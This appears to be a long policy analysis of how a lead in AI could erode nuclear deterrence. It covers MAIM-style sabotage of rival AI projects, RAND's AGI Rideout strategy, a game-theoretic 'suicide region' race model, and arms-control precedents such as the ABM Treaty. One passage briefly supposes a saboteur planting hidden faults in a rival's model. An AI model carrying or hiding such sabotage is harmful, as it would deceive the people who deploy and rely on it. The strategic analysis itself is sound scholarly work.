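|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader builds a shield at the ordinary pace | 10 | 1 | 5 | none |
| AI makes this 3.6 times faster | 2.8 | 1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| The same, but the rival has quick countermeasures | 2.8 | 1 | 1.5 | none |
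| The leader secretly improves its analysis of existing satellite data | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

A state with weaker AI therefore gains a lot from countermeasures it can build quickly, but these help much less against a threat it hasn't noticed. Winter-Levy observes that a state can see its rival cover the ocean in sensors, but may never learn that the rival's software has become much better at analyzing intelligence the rival already collects.

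American and British aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear test by picking up radioactive particles, but the Modern War Institute at West Point expects no equivalent signal when a state first develops superintelligence. It also thinks that decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding may be short and hard to assess at the time. Even the leading state may not know when its rival is vulnerable or when the opportunity has passed.

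A small lead is much less dangerous than a large one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its position as a great power.

The forum essay on superintelligence and the second strike is more pessimistic about states that fall far behind. Its writer doubts that finding and destroying the weapons would be enough to undermine deterrence, because decoys are cheap and no attacker could be sure of success. But the essay treats nuclear weapons mainly as a way for a state to gain time to improve its own AI and develop new ways to retaliate. A state that can't develop or deploy AI gains little from the delay, and the writer expects it to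 lose eventually to better technology and greater industrial output.

That conclusion is too strong if simple countermeasures keep working. A state without good AI can still dig tunnels, move its launchers and write sealed orders for its submarine commanders. But it faces a serious problem if each measure works for a shorter time than the last, because the leader responds faster each time while it responds only about as quickly as before.

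### Coercion without disarming a rival

A state with a large AI lead might be able to get what it wants without threatening its rival's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A state with much better AI might win many wars of this kind. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

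In the forum essay's example of coercion in small steps, the United States uses AI to build up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan and uses propaganda to persuade China's elite that they could not win a war. It also slows China's industry and military research with attacks it could plausibly deny. Each success makes the next demand easier. The writer expects AI advisers to protect leaders from some of this manipulation.

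It is hard to predict which demand would lead to war. Suppose each demand has a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. A leader might accept that risk once, but over ten demands the total risk would be 26 per cent. The rival can also foresee further demands, so it may refuse an early one even if the issue is minor.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a large economic lead would give a state this kind of control. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on what it cares about most. Winter-Levy says that resolve matters more than strength in deciding who wins a dispute between nuclear states. These cases are good evidence that wealth can't force a nuclear state to give up its vital interests, but weaker evidence about less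 important disputes or forms of pressure that don't exist yet.

### What measurements of AI research can settle

The disagreement comes down mainly to four assumptions.

| Question | Pimpale | Winter-Levy and Lalwani |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can AI produce working hardware? | Two to five years for the whole plan | Missile defences take years, and armed forces adopt new technology slowly |
| Will the rival notice in time? | Perhaps not, if the leader hides its work | Probably, unless the advance is mainly in software |
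| Can a state with weaker AI keep up? | For a while, but the leader finds new counters faster | Probably, because many countermeasures are simple |
| How certain must an attacker be? | Less certain if it has a strong shield | Almost completely certain, without a full test |

Current measurements are most informative about software. Pimpale cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which 2026 models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take people an hour. He expects AI to manage tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to a 40-hour working week in just over two years, well before his scenario begins. His assumptions about programming therefore look cautious.

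Pimpale's assumptions about engineering have much less support. He describes current models as poor at physical reasoning, but expects companies to fix this by buying better training data. He also cites research that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. But exposure measures how closely the work matches what AI can do, not how much AI would reduce the cost or time of building a rocket.

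Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but report "very few measurements of its impact". They want large studies of what the best models contribute to research. Those studies would not show how quickly armed forces could put that research to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that the military effect depends mainly on how well institutions absorb AI, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone with a wired jaw.

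The most useful measurements would cover whole projects, from design to tested product. If Golden Dome's contractors use AI heavily, for example, the price of their prototype interceptors and the time between redesigns would be better evidence than another score on a programming test. A sharp fall in both would support Pimpale, while fast design followed by years of testing would support Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

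Patell and Guest argue that fear of an American AI lead could raise the risk of a preventive attack even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. A rival would have to consider whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to gain it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming the one before. It would then see a 6 per cent chance of all three, which might be too low to justify a war. If progress in AI raised the first two figures to 90 per cent each, the combined chance would be 24 per cent, and the rival would have a much stronger reason to attack the AI programme before the lead grew.

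## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the AGI Rideout strategy

A government that fears losing its second strike to a rival's AI programme could attack that programme. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on that possibility. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

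RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster during the race, whatever AI its rivals build, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

The two strategies conflict over how to build a data centre. MAIM works best if AI projects are easy to watch and damage, while the Rideout strategy would make them as hard to damage as possible.

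### How sabotage is supposed to deter

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. Second, China therefore sabotages the American project and delays it by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

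He puts the chances of these steps at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before. His figures imply four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but doesn't delay the project by six months | 28% |
| China delays the project, and the United States carries on anyway | 17% |
| China delays the project, and the United States backs down | 25% |

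On these figures, if China attacks, there is a 40% chance that the United States refuses to back down. It might then just move its computers underground, or go to war. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs some estimate of how likely it is that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

A secure second strike would make the whole sequence less likely. IAPS notes that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of nuclear warheads usable for retaliation. If China's confidence that it could retaliate halved the chance that it expected to lose its power, the chance of the last outcome would also halve, to about 13 per cent.

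MAIM requires each side to know a lot about the other. China must see how fast American AI is advancing and judge when waiting would be too dangerous. The United States must believe that China can and would attack its data centres. If the two then agree to slow down, each has to check that the other isn't racing in secret.

IAPS suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. It suggests they should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can spy on a project and damage it by hacking has less need for missiles.

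Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace because a state gains nothing from racing if its rivals will wreck the project before it succeeds. The attacker could also start with cyber-attacks and covert damage to cables or power connections, long before any missile strike, and both governments could negotiate in between. China would probably have to limit its own AI, since the United States is unlikely to accept sabotage by a state that is still racing.

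Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. The saboteur would also be attacking a country with working nuclear weapons, so it would need a secure second strike of its own to discourage a severe response.

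### Where the threat could fail

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an AI project can grow gradually, with the leading state adding computing power in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. IAPS collects the arguments for and against MAIM, drawing on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's answer to MAIM's critics. One reply is that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would shoot. Minor sabotage could also show the leading state what its rival will not tolerate.

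Vagueness may restrain the leader, but its rival still has to decide when to act. Suppose the rival's analysts review the leader's programme every three months, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that superintelligence is close. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A government might escape serious consequences after a mistaken cyber-attack, but not after a mistaken missile strike. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

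The leader could also hide its computers or spread them out. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. IAPS replies that computing power is still very concentrated, and that moving it into hardened sites would delay the leader and give its rival time to catch up. A saboteur might also plant hidden faults in a model, or claim to have done so, and the leader might be afraid to use the model militarily.

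Sabotaging a rival's AI training is in one respect much easier than destroying its nuclear force, because the sabotage doesn't have to be complete. An attacker that missed six missile submarines could still be devastated in retaliation. Suppose instead that the AI leader trains at 20 equal sites and an attacker disables 14. If the remaining sites can share the work efficiently, a training run that would have taken six months takes 20 months. But the leader can repair the damage, so the attacker has to keep attacking, and each attack risks starting a war.

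The least dangerous forms of sabotage are also the easiest to withstand. States routinely hack one another without treating it as war. Strikes on data centres would do more damage, but the victim might take them for the start of a general attack, because its economy and armed forces depend on the same computers. IAPS thinks an American government would probably prefer a settlement, since voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. It also recognises that leaders may refuse to look weak. Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoia.

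The threat also works only for a limited time, because a state that finished its superintelligence before the attack could perhaps use it to block the attack. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a game in which two states have agreed to restrain their AI development, but each can secretly cheat. The closer AGI seems, the less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 6 points, and a rival that discovers it can impose a penalty of 2 points a year until AGI arrives. With five years left, the penalties would total 10 points, which is more than the gain from cheating. With two years left, they would total only 4, and less if the rival took months to discover the cheating.

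Defenders of MAIM can answer that the final stage would probably last months or years, long enough for a watchful rival to react. IAPS considers this likely, but concedes that an unexpected breakthrough could leave the rival too little time.

In the RAND model, only measures that affect what happens after AGI arrives might still deter cheating near the end. A nuclear force that could survive the new AI would be one such measure, because the threat to retaliate would still work after it was too late to sabotage the project.

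### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared catastrophe would have no effect on an AGI race already under way, however large the catastrophe. He models two players who must each decide when to deploy an AGI that could go wrong and ruin them both.

Tan's model runs in continuous time, but a one-step simplification reproduces the main result. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *S* the value of coming second, *D* the loss if the AI goes wrong, *p* the chance that it does, and *I* the cost of deploying it. A state that is sure its rival will deploy if it doesn't can choose between:

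deploying first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

coming second: (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The expected loss from catastrophe, *pD*, is the same in both lines and cancels out. The state should therefore move first if:

***V* > *S* + *I* ÷ (1 − *p*)**

If the state could instead count on its rival to hold back, it would compare deployment with the status quo and find it worthwhile only if *V* exceeded (*I* + *pD*) ÷ (1 − *p*). This threshold is much higher when *D* is large. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

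The table assumes that winning is worth 30 points, coming second is worth nothing, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and deployment subtracts 8 points.

| Loss from catastrophe | Result of deploying first | Result of coming second | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −20 | *V* between 10 and 35 |
| 500 | −84 | −100 | *V* between 10 and 135 |

Deploying first is better by 16 points in both rows. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger and does not discourage the race. For the same reason, Tan expects smaller AI disasters would not be effective warnings.

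The loser of Tan's race has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike to deter the winner, because Tan assumes that the winner's AI would overpower the loser in every field, making second place worth approximately nothing. A loser whose nuclear weapons could still survive and reach their targets would have much more left than that. If coming second were worth 20 points in the example, it would give the same result as deploying first, and the pressure to race would disappear. This threshold is the same whatever the size of the catastrophe. Second place could still be worse than first, as long as the difference didn't justify the drawbacks and risk of rushing.

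The cancellation also depends on the risk being the same whichever state deploys. Suppose a state that is behind would have to skip safety tests to deploy first, which would raise its chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, the state would score −30 by rushing and −20 by waiting, so it should wait.

The catastrophe also does not cancel out if the rival might hold back. In the table's first row, racing makes sense if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 20 per cent. In the second row, where the catastrophe is bigger, that chance would have to be above 84 per cent. A bigger catastrophe therefore restrains a state that has some trust in its rival to hold back. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He answers that their model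 applies to states that have not yet begun to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse or misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a government would assume that its rival will go ahead regardless.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for damages of 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. That might deter a company, but no court could collect the damages from a nuclear power. The other is to share the prize, which raises the value of coming second. A secure second-strike force also raises that value, and a state can build one without its rival's consent.

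### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the race to AGI to a trip down river rapids. The crew has limited control over the boat's speed and can't see far ahead, so much of the task is keeping it upright. Frelinger and Mueller use "AGI" loosely to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at a fairly wide range of work and can improve itself with little human help.

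Their model is the change in the nuclear balance from the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both had forces that could survive one. Frelinger calls time "an asset", because leaders with secure forces could safely wait in a crisis.

The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, and it would learn to develop countermeasures quickly when a rival's AI produced a new military threat. According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the paper, the specific measures are:

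- hardening AI infrastructure, dispersing it and adding spare capacity, as well as protecting key personnel;
- a new Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures;
- a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would monitor rivals' AI and look for dangerous military applications;
- coordination through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office.

The review adds that Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure, because such attacks could themselves lead to a catastrophic war.

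The reviewer doubts their claim that all this would be relatively cheap. For data centres, at least, the claim is plausible. If hardening and dispersal added 10 per cent to the cost of each one, the same budget would buy about 9 per cent less computing power. That would slow a project slightly, which would be worth accepting if it prevented an attack that could delay the work by a year. New agencies could be a bigger problem, since they often add delays and compete with existing ones, and the strategy depends on speed.

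The reviewer also sees a contradiction in the proposal for an intelligence centre. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when its rival is about to reach AGI, yet they expect the state to notice dangerous applications in time. The distinction is reasonable for physical weapons but much less convincing for software, which a rival can improve without anyone noticing, as Winter-Levy pointed out.

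Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up with the other in AI, and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would achieve little while the two countries distrust each other so much. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks AI will probably advance gradually and unevenly, with new discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. If progress were sudden, resilience might only postpone defeat, which is also the reviewer's main criticism of Rideout.

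### A nuclear state two years behind

Suppose the state with 300 warheads in the opening example is two years behind its rival in AI. Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, which is generally thought to be ahead, but it may suit the weaker side even better, because that side has more to fear from its rival's progress.

Under MAIM, this state would spy on the leader's AI projects and announce that it would not tolerate a bid for dominance. It would prepare cyber-attacks to use early and physical sabotage to use later, and would offer to limit its own AI in return for restraint by the leader.

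The saboteur's AI lag weakens this plan. If the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a leader two years ahead would have models that can handle tasks about 34 times as long as the saboteur's models can. The leader could use them to find and repair many of the flaws that the saboteur hoped to exploit. Cyber-attack is the safest form of sabotage, but a large AI lead would probably rule it out first.

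The state would then have to consider more dangerous methods. The table uses invented figures and assumes that being disarmed and a nuclear war are equally bad. On that assumption, sabotage is worth the risk if the chance of being disarmed, multiplied by the chance that sabotage would prevent it, exceeds the chance that sabotage would start a nuclear war.

| Method | Chance that it stops the project | Chance that it starts a nuclear war | Worthwhile if the chance of being disarmed is above |
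|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Covert physical sabotage | 40% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Missile strike | 50% | 20% | 40% |

If a stronger AI defence cut the success rate of cyber-attacks from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the threshold in the first row would rise to 20 per cent. The table's thresholds are probably all too low, because a state that can be disarmed won't necessarily be attacked. If being disarmed were only half as bad as nuclear war, the threshold for a missile strike would be 80 per cent.

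Under Rideout, the state would leave the leader's data centres alone and protect its own ability to retaliate. It would start with measures that don't need good AI, such as sealed orders and covered shelters. A small team with its own budget would look for new threats and respond to them quickly. The state would also protect its laboratories to avoid falling further behind.

Being second in AI might have some advantages. A RAND paper on managing AI risk suggests that if harmful AI incidents become more common, resilience to them could be a source of strategic advantage. A careful follower could let the leader make the first mistakes, but this helps only if the leader makes them before gaining a decisive military advantage.

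Rideout fails if threats arrive faster than the state can counter them. Suppose the state takes 18 months to notice and counter each new threat, and its rival's AI produces threats in months 0, 24, 36, 42 and 45. For the first three years, the state never faces more than one uncountered threat at a time, and its other safeguards can make up for the one at risk. By month 45 it faces three, which could be enough to expose its submarines, launchers and command links at the same time.

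| The leader's progress | MAIM | Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | Risks a war over a lead that might never have disarmed anyone | Works well, because the state has time to adapt |
| Fast and visible | Has its best chance, if the data centres are still vulnerable | Fails if countermeasures come too late |
| Fast and hidden | Fails, because the state doesn't know what to attack or when | Works only if its existing safeguards also stop threats it hasn't foreseen |

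In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) identifies seven basic strategies for superintelligence, including deterrence, and argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions. He warns that committing to one too early or too late closes off other options. Starting with Rideout makes sense for the state in the example because, unlike a war, sealed orders and shelters are useful whatever the leader does. Good countermeasures also reduce the state's chance of being disarmed. If they lowered that chance from 25 per cent to 10, covert physical sabotage would no longer be worth the risk, given the figures in the table above.

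The leader's own version of Rideout could upset this. While the leader's data centres are exposed, the weaker state can put off deciding whether to sabotage them. Once the leader begins moving them underground, the weaker state must decide before the work is finished, and a frightened government might attack. The leader could reduce the danger by hardening its data centres slowly, or by holding back the sensors and interceptors that the weaker state fears most, so that it still trusts its second strike when sabotage is no longer possible.

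## The ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as models for agreements

A leading state could calm its rival by holding back the sensors and interceptors that the rival fears most, but could change its mind a year later. A treaty makes such restraint harder to reverse. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to retaliation. In the Biological Weapons Convention of the same year, a much larger group of states gave up weapons that are cheap to make and expensive to defend against.

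The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and its worst known violation was a single radar station. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

### A limit on defences

The ABM Treaty banned either side from defending its whole country against ballistic missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend only its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each.

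Other clauses closed loopholes. Neither side could develop, test or deploy interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles. Each side had to build new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland could guide interceptors.

The present American system has only 44 interceptors, but it would break the ABM Treaty because those interceptors, based in Alaska and California, defend the whole country. In 1972 the limit on location mattered at least as much as the limit on numbers, since interceptors around Moscow could not protect Leningrad. The Moscow interceptors could still be a problem for a small nuclear power such as Britain, which spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme of decoys and hardened warheads, mainly so that its submarine missiles could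 get past them.

The United States signed the ABM Treaty even though it had the better technology. President Nixon took office in 1969 believing in nuclear superiority and saw the American lead in missile defence as one of his main bargaining chips, writes the historian James Cameron. But Congress no longer supported superiority. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger apparently expected Moscow to reject an offer to let each side defend only its capital, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. But Soviet leaders preferred tight limits, because they had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in their interest, and they could keep their existing system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger then tried to persuade them to allow more sites.

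The American missile-defence site in North Dakota became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. So in signing the ABM Treaty, the United States had given up a larger defence that it probably would not have paid for anyway. The treaty prevented a race in missile defences, but according to the National Security Archive, it slowed the offensive race only marginally, if at all. Both sides added thousands of warheads over the next 15 years.

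### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own satellites to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. They raised suspected violations with a joint commission, which, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, could not impose sanctions.

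In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. Katayev (1986), a Soviet arms control official, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty because its antenna faced into the country. The Soviet foreign minister publicly admitted the violation in 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). The Soviet Union began dismantling the radar in 1990 to clear the way for a new arms treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

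Satellites found the radar in time because it was enormous and slow to build. Construction began around 1979 and American analysts expected the radar to start operating in 1987, so the satellite found it about halfway through construction. If AI had let the Soviet Union build 3.6 times as fast, as in the earlier example, the eight years would have shrunk to just over two, and the radar would have been operating before anyone noticed it. Satellites now photograph the ground far more often, which would shorten the delay in detection.

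### Why the United States left

In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue states", and that the hostility behind it had gone. Either side could leave after six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (White House, *Statement by the President*, 2002).

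Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that President Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia. Russia's thousands of warheads gave him reason to be calm. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

The ABM Treaty held while each side expected the other to answer new defences with more missiles. It ended when the United States stopped worrying about that response, at a time when Russia was poor and fairly friendly. This is a discouraging precedent for a state that hopes a treaty will protect it after its rival has pulled far ahead.

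A longer notice period for withdrawal would help. The ABM Treaty's six months was enough in 2002, because the United States didn't have all 44 interceptors in place until 2017. Pimpale thinks a state with a large AI lead could build a much bigger shield in three to five years. If the shield took three years and the weaker state needed five to add submarines or missiles, the weaker state would need at least two years' notice to be ready in time.

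### Giving up biological weapons

Defence against disease is expensive mainly because the attacker chooses the disease. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vaccine stockpile against one pathogen costs $1 billion and that an attacker can add a pathogen to its arsenal for $10 million. The defender then spends 100 times as much per pathogen as the attacker, a cost-exchange ratio of 100, and preparing for 20 pathogens costs the defender $20 billion. For this reason, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investing in defence could keep the world safe if anyone could obtain very capable AI.

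Some defences avoid this problem. Masks, air filters and early detection of outbreaks cost a lot to set up for a whole country, but they work against many diseases, including ones the attacker hasn't thought of yet. Once they are in place, defending against each additional airborne pathogen costs much less.

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His officials had found that the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that an American programme would show poorer countries that such weapons worked. The United States gained from keeping mass destruction expensive, because it could afford weapons that poorer countries could not.

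Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered the president saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs on it. A secure nuclear force therefore made biological weapons easier to give up. A state that lost its ability to retaliate might turn to biological weapons, as the forum post on superintelligence and the second strike suggests.

But Soviet leaders also had a nuclear force that could survive an attack, and they expanded their biological programme after signing the convention. Much of it operated under a civilian agency, Biopreparat. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A secure second strike removes one reason to build biological weapons, but it does not guarantee that a government will stop.

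### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it has no inspectors. It is hard to tell from satellite images whether a facility makes vaccines or weapons, because both require much of the same equipment. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

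In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first found this plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme.

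Even a willing government can have trouble enforcing a ban. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officials had kept a small amount of toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed.

States spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

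AI could at least help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose that a country has 10,000 laboratories, five of which break the rules, and that software flags 90 per cent of those five and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which only four or five would be breaking the rules. A flag would therefore be a poor basis for an accusation, but inspectors could feasibly check every flagged laboratory if the country agreed to let them in.

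Restraint by AI companies now matters as well as restraint by governments. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than states can write rules, for instance by deciding how to release a model. A company that released a model able to help make biological weapons might undo some of what Nixon was trying to achieve.

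### Limits on interceptors, satellites and submarine hunting

A new limit on interceptors would have to be based on how many weapons the weaker side could still fire. In the earlier example, China could fire 31 of its present warheads after an American first strike, or 50 if its arsenal grew to 1,000. The table assumes that each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, that the attacker divides its shots evenly, and that there are no decoys.

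| Interceptors allowed | Warheads that get through, of 31 | Warheads that get through, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 11 | 26 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 2 |

The 1972 limit of 100 interceptors would leave China with very little deterrent if they could defend the whole United States. A limit of 44 would leave China with a serious deterrent and less reason to build more warheads.

States can count interceptor silos by satellite. Interceptors on ships are harder to count, because the same launch tubes can hold several kinds of missile and inspectors would have to look inside. A complete ban on interceptors in orbit would be much easier to check than a limit of, say, 1,000, which would require inspecting every satellite before launch. One test against a missile in flight would reveal a forbidden programme, and a state would be unwise to rely on orbiting interceptors it had never tested.

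A limit on radar satellites would protect mobile launchers by leaving longer gaps between passes, during which the launchers could move unseen. A radar satellite has to send out pulses, which the country below can detect, so a state could also check whether its rival was keeping a promise not to scan the roads around its missile bases. It could not check how well the rival's AI analysed the images, or whether the rival was buying pictures from private companies. It also could not detect when satellites with ordinary cameras were photographing the roads, because cameras send out no pulses.

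A submarine sanctuary would be an agreed area of sea that attack submarines and tracking drones must not enter. Its owner could monitor it with seabed sensors. If the sensors take 20 days on average to detect an intruder, one that stays for 60 days has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught. Quiet drones might take longer to detect, and the country that sent them could deny it. Russia and China would benefit most, since they already keep their missile submarines in home waters. The United States would gain little directly and would want something in return.

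Inspections can also make forces easier to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work is discussed in a War on the Rocks article, argue that arms control is so rare partly because a state must show enough to prove that it is complying, and its rival learns secrets in the process. An inspector who counts mobile launchers in their shelters also learns which shelters are full. The owner could allow a count in garrison and then move the launchers out of sight.

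### Limits on AI research, and shared advances

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track AI chips. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a similar agreement, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Both agreements are meant mainly to keep people from losing control of AI, but slower progress would also give weaker states time to protect their nuclear forces.

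Inspectors could check how much computing power a state has more easily than what the state uses it for. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the other 1 per cent would be 200,000, which may be too few for a secret project to keep up with the open ones but still plenty to run an existing model on weapons research.

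A ban that covered only weapons research would be extremely hard to verify. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often identical. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. This could help with AI inside weapons, but a civilian model used to design better sonar would look like any other civilian model.

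Clear evidence may not be enough either. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique of the plan, warns that officials may interpret ambiguous findings to suit themselves. The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar supports this worry, since the Soviet government denied a violation that one of its own officials had acknowledged in writing.

Sharing AI would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals without stopping progress. Plan A would let many countries catch up to near the frontier, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) wants early agreements to share the power that AI brings as well as its material benefits, because some governments would not be satisfied with money alone. At the rate of progress AISI measured, a leader that shared its models after six months could handle cybersecurity tasks about 2.4 times as long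 as its rival could, a far smaller gap than a two-year lag would leave.

If the leading state shared its AI models, the rival could test them but could not tell whether the leading state had kept a better one. When President Reagan offered in the 1980s to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev doubted him, replying that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Sharing also spreads dangerous abilities. The leading state could reduce that risk by sharing mainly defensive tools, such as those that find flaws in command software, but the rival would reasonably fear a hidden trap in them.

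### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to make states far more productive. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he proposes that they use this capacity to build defensive systems on a huge scale, under mutual verification. States could keep competing for now while they prepare plans, then switch to defence late in the race, when the danger had become obvious and AI could carry out the change quickly.

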